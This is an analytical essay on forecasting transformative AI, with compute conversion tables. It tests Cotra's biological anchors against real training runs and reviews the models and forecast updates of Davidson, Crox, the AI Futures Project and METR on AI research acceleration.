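The anchors can be tested against real training runs. The physical totals below for named models are rough estimates by Epoch AI, whose range for GPT-5 is 2e25 to 2e26 FLOP. The last row is an illustration, chosen because Kaplan said most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP. To convert each total into 2020 terms, the table multiplies it by three or by six for every year since 2020, a range that covers Epoch's main estimates of algorithmic progress.

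| Model | Physical FLOP | 2020 terms, threefold progress | 2020 terms, sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 3e23 | 3e23 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | 6e26 | 5e27 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 7e25 | 2e28 | 5e29 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 1e29 | 4e30 |
| Illustrative 2026 run | 1e26 | 7e28 | 5e30 |

At either rate, GPT-5 passed the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28, and nothing like 30% economic growth has followed. That makes the lifetime anchor less likely, although Cotra had given it only 5%. The illustrative run falls short of the short-horizon median of 1e31 by a factor of about 140 at the slower rate and about two at the faster one, so the lower half of that anchor is in some doubt as well. The genome and medium-horizon medians are still hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times larger than the run.

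These conversions assume larger algorithmic gains than Cotra allowed in her own model. She capped gains through 2100 at 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Threefold progress a year gives a 729-fold gain over six years, and sixfold progress a year gives about 47,000-fold, which is more than she allowed for any anchor except evolution. Under her cap, the illustrative run counts as at most 1e28 FLOP, a thousand times below the short-horizon median. Either the cap was far too low, or gains measured on benchmarks overstate progress towards transformative AI.

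The cap looks weaker than the conversion, because so little research went into it. But the conversion assumes that better methods and more computation are interchangeable, which Yudkowsky's Go example calls into question. Nobody knows how a model built with 2020 methods and 5e30 FLOP would compare with 2026 models.

Training runs that fall short of transformative AI can only count against the low anchors. If transformative AI needs 1e38 FLOP, every model so far should have fallen short, and all of them have. The evidence against the high anchors is how capable models have become. In the data Epoch AI collected, METR's time horizon was about 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

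If developers again added as many orders of magnitude as they added between GPT-3 and the illustrative 2026 run, they would reach about 2e34 FLOP at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, close to the medium-horizon median, and 7e37 at the faster rate, close to the long-horizon median. Someone who thinks a second jump of that size would be more than enough should put less weight on the long-horizon anchor, and reduce the weight even more on the evolution anchor, which is beyond the second jump at both rates. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about AI models that uses no evidence from biology.

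No anchor can be confirmed before someone trains a transformative model. That training run would rule out estimates that require more compute than it used, but a smaller run might also have worked.

### Task lengths and training horizons

Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that METR's results ruled out the "seconds" anchor, because models had already mastered most tasks that take people seconds and were about to reach tasks that take a full day. He thought the "years" anchor was unlikely too, because people can divide most projects into pieces that take less than a year.

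But METR tests finished models, while Cotra's horizons describe how often a model gets feedback during training. If models can do day-long tasks and still aren't transformative, then transformative AI needs more than that ability, but training with feedback every few seconds might still produce it. Cotra expected long horizons because of the need to train a model that learns as efficiently as people do, and splitting up projects doesn't make that any easier.

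METR's results may even favour the short-horizon anchor. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next piece of text, with feedback on each prediction, and they can now do tasks that take people hours. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks gives feedback less often, but it was the smaller part of training for at least some models of 2025. Epoch AI estimated it at about 10% of pretraining compute for OpenAI's o3, and between 10% and 100% for Grok 4. Skills learned from frequent feedback seem to carry over to long tasks better than Cotra feared. This evidence gets weaker as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, because the models are also learning from longer horizons.

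### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

Yudkowsky had predicted that developers would reach human-level AI by a method that used computation differently from the one Cotra imagined, and that the new method could not be treated as a slightly faster version of hers. The 2026 LessWrong reply argued that test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer, was such a change. Epoch's estimates give this argument some support. GPT-3 took about 160 times the training compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, but GPT-5 took only about three times that of GPT-4. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thought the change was too small to show up in a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude.

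In data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. If the older trend had continued after February 2025, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, which the older trend would have taken nearly three more years to reach.

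How much of this came from reasoning is less certain. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so it partly compares an earlier period with a later one. The near-doubling that Epoch earlier dated to April 2024 is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. METR's time horizons give a later date, October 2024, and a smaller acceleration, 40%.

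Whether this counts as a paradigm change depends on which of Yudkowsky's standards one applies. He said that even an improvement within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculations if it reduced the compute needed by more than half every two years, and by this standard he was right several times. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design in which a network uses only some of its parts for each input, though he didn't expect it to succeed. It has since become common. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this kind from December 2024, used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and scores higher on Epoch's index.

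He also thought that three decades would bring larger changes, perhaps including an AI with major components that aren't neural networks. Reasoning models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, as GPT-3 was, so no change that large has happened. This doesn't count heavily against him, because he allowed that if AI arrived early, it might arrive before any such change. Alexander credited him for reasoning that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better, and that both possibilities pointed to dates before 2050.

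Reasoning models create a problem for the method that faster algorithmic progress can't fix. Cotra's requirement counts only the computation used in training. A developer can now get better answers by spending more on training or by running the model for longer on each question, so two systems trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in ability.

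## How forecasters moved to earlier dates, and what moved them

Tom Davidson's 2023 model dealt with part of this problem by tracking the computation available for running AI systems as well as for training them. In the model, a developer can reach full automation sooner by running weaker systems on an enormous scale. Davidson made a bigger change to Cotra's method in the same Open Philanthropy report by letting AI that automates part of research speed up further progress. He kept her distribution for the compute requirement and still got a median of 2043 instead of 2053.

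Davidson's milestone was also harder to reach than Cotra's. He forecast AI that could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably put the AI to work within a year if it made this a priority.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Davidson measured AI systems by the share of cognitive tasks they could readily do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. His effective FLOP gap is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of these tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of one to eight. The model adds two more orders of magnitude between about 1% and 20%. His median estimate for full automation was 1e36 FLOP, which puts the 20% mark at 1e32 and the 1% mark near 1e30.

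He acknowledged that his evidence for the size of the gap was weak. He guessed that crossing it might take two jumps as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which suggested about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and chimpanzees suggested about two orders of magnitude.

If AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so the work done each year rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). It can rise further because developers can run many copies of the AI. Based on his guess about how much the remaining human tasks would slow the work, Davidson sets an upper limit of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore speeds up the work by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half speeds it up by a factor of 2 to 8.

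Davidson defined "takeoff" as the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. With his preferred settings, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research and about five if it does. When he varied the settings over many simulated runs, the median was about three years. He attributed about six of the ten years between his date and Cotra's to AI's contribution, and about two to faster growth in spending.

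Sources also give 2040 as the model's original date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast discussed below, attributes that year to the settings Davidson chose. Probably 2040 comes from a single run with those settings, while 2043 is the median when the settings vary.

Davidson repeated Cotra's largest mistake by assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years. He knew this might be too slow. He wrote that most measurements showed a doubling every one to two years, and that a faster rate would bring his date forward by two to five years.

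One critic found that the model's code makes early tasks easier when a user makes the hardest tasks harder. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training compute, but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. The gap between the two requirements grows from four orders of magnitude to seven. The code then stretches the spacing below 20% as well, so doing 5% of tasks takes only about a twelfth of the compute it took before. In the model, investment surges once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the surge comes about two and a half years sooner. There is no good reason for this effect. The default forecast doesn't depend on such a change, but the model is a poor tool for testing other views about which tasks are hard.

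### Crox's rerun

Crox's 2025 update predicted the date of full economic automation, meaning AI that could do any task people were doing in 2020 at a competitive price. Switching the model to Epoch AI's faster growth rates moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, lowering the compute requirement instead moved it to 2032, and making both changes moved it to late 2028. Crox then worked out three scenarios separately, two of which assumed that growth would slow. Full automation came in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one, with a mean of 2030.

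To get the new requirement, Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP, using 2022 as the base year for algorithms. On Davidson's curve, going from 2.5% to full automation takes a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute. This puts full automation at 2e32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than the original 1e36.

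Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. He relied partly on a METR test in which AI systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for the same research-engineering problems. The exact share matters less than the assumed distance from 1% to 100%, which Crox took from Davidson. On Davidson's curve, assuming 1% instead of 10% raises the requirement by roughly one order of magnitude, or about a year of progress at the rates Crox used. The starting point for the requirement was now observed ability instead of brains and evolution, although the distance from 1% to 100% was still based a little on biology.

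In Crox's central scenario for the end of 2025, AI could do at least 10% of AI research tasks, early agents were starting to work, and the revenue of frontier companies was up three- to tenfold. There is no agreed way to measure the share of research tasks AI can do. The revenue forecast was right. Todd's figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* show 4.7-fold growth in 2025, excluding Google's Gemini.

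### Time horizons in place of brains

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, also kept effective compute and dropped the biological anchors. For its December 2025 model, the group estimated how METR's time horizon grows with effective compute, guessed how long a horizon AI would need to take over a company's coding, and calculated how much effective compute that would take. The model then simulates how quickly developers reach that amount, including the help they get from AI.

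The group's previous model, from April 2025, had given 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave a later date of 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the difference to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research, an effect the group had overestimated.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, citing newly tested models and a faster trend in METR's data. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one. That second change is open to the same complaint Yudkowsky made about Kokotajlo's version of Cotra's spreadsheet, since no measurement shows how long a horizon full automation requires.

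The group acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and gave most weight instead to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In a simplified calculation, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and took 20 as the level for full coding automation. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts full coding automation in May 2028.

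Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but estimates of its current level differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and warned that its method probably underestimated uplift. Starting from 4 instead of 2 moves the forecast date to September 2027, and starting from 1.1 moves it to October 2029.

The group forecasts several milestones, and its dates are easy to misread without the definitions.

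| Milestone | Meaning | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 (made December 2025), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 (August 2026). Whole group: likely during 2027 (November 2026) |
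| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster (November 2026) |

### Cotra's own dates

Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in her 2022 update. By then she had a somewhat lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research and so bring about the rest of the transformation. She also thought developers might not have to train models to learn as efficiently as people do. That requirement had been her main reason for expecting long horizons, so doubting it made the short-horizon anchor, which requires less compute, more plausible.

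In January 2026 she made a narrower forecast, about the software tasks METR uses. Her median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought this forecast was much too low. She had started from a model with a five-hour horizon, and METR had since estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model. She didn't take the estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the model's results on the 19 longest tasks, each estimated to take a person over eight hours. It had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026.

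She also gave a reason why long tasks might soon stop being much harder than medium ones. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually breaks down into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of AI agents might be able to do projects of any length. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

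### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved forecasters more than any other evidence that year. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as measured by the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

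The doubling is less certain than the headlines suggested. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

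Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models. METR's judgement deserves a good deal of weight, but forecasters who use the 80% figure are trusting its reading of evidence they haven't seen.

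Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than making researchers twice as fast. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole speedup has to come from algorithmic progress. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving sixfold, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.7 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

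Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so a two- to threefold speed-up from labour alone requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra thought that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. That result is conditional, and superintelligence is a much higher bar than transformative AI, so it doesn't replace her medians of 2050 and 2040.

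If Cotra's figure is right, research automation is well ahead of Crox's central scenario, in which AI could do 20% of AI research tasks at the end of 2026 and 50% a year later. By Davidson's formula, a tenfold increase in research labour implies that AI is doing between 54% and 90% of the tasks. Crox also expected AI's help to barely change the overall pace of progress before 2028. His forecast that most of society would become aware of advanced AI during 2026 is harder to score. The AI Futures Project had made a similar prediction about public attention, and found that the survey it was using showed no change, even though AI seemed much more prominent.

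### How far the assessment should move a forecast

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. They later raised this to 75%. METR's assessment implied that AI was now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

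They then tried several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, their model gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work. The model had also just failed badly, and the group could not say with confidence why. Keeping only the runs that fit the new observation doesn't fix whatever caused the model to give that observation such a low probability.

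Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he had moved strongly towards thinking that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. That acceleration would require better AI to supply more research labour, the labour to produce more research despite limited computation, and the research to produce better AI.

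He thought the assessment was strong evidence about the supply of labour. It was weaker evidence about limits on computation. A doubling in the pace of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but computation could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson was less confident of continuing acceleration than the AI Futures Project, and his caution seems right, because a twofold speed-up can't show whether a limit exists at fivefold.

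### The case for later dates

AI academics have given much later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which their median date for artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI as capable as people, was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Their answers also changed a great deal depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability.

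General intelligence is a broader milestone than automating AI research, so these dates don't directly contradict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They fit badly with the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, but they are weak evidence against it. The academics answered about three years before METR's assessment, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many had no settled view. Prediction markets already pointed to earlier dates by December 2025, when an aggregate of them implied even odds of general intelligence by 2030.

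The best argument for a long delay is that AI may do some tasks extremely well long before it can do the rest. Davidson pointed out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, most of it in farming, by methods that brought them nowhere near automating everything. AI has the greatest advantage where training data is plentiful and answers are easy to check. METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from such tasks, so it is a weaker guide to jobs where success is hard to define.

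Data could also run short for the remaining tasks. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland's own dates are later than the model's partly because he doubts this. In August, Halstead similarly cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for errors nobody has thought of.

Some of the recent speed may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early 2026 data, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Spending may also be a limit by about 2030. Crox calculated that the next generation of data centres would by then cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. Faster algorithmic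 progress could make up for this, unless many of the best algorithms only work at larger scales, as Davidson has suggested.

Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if developers went as fast as technically possible, so a pause could make all its dates too early without showing that its model was wrong.
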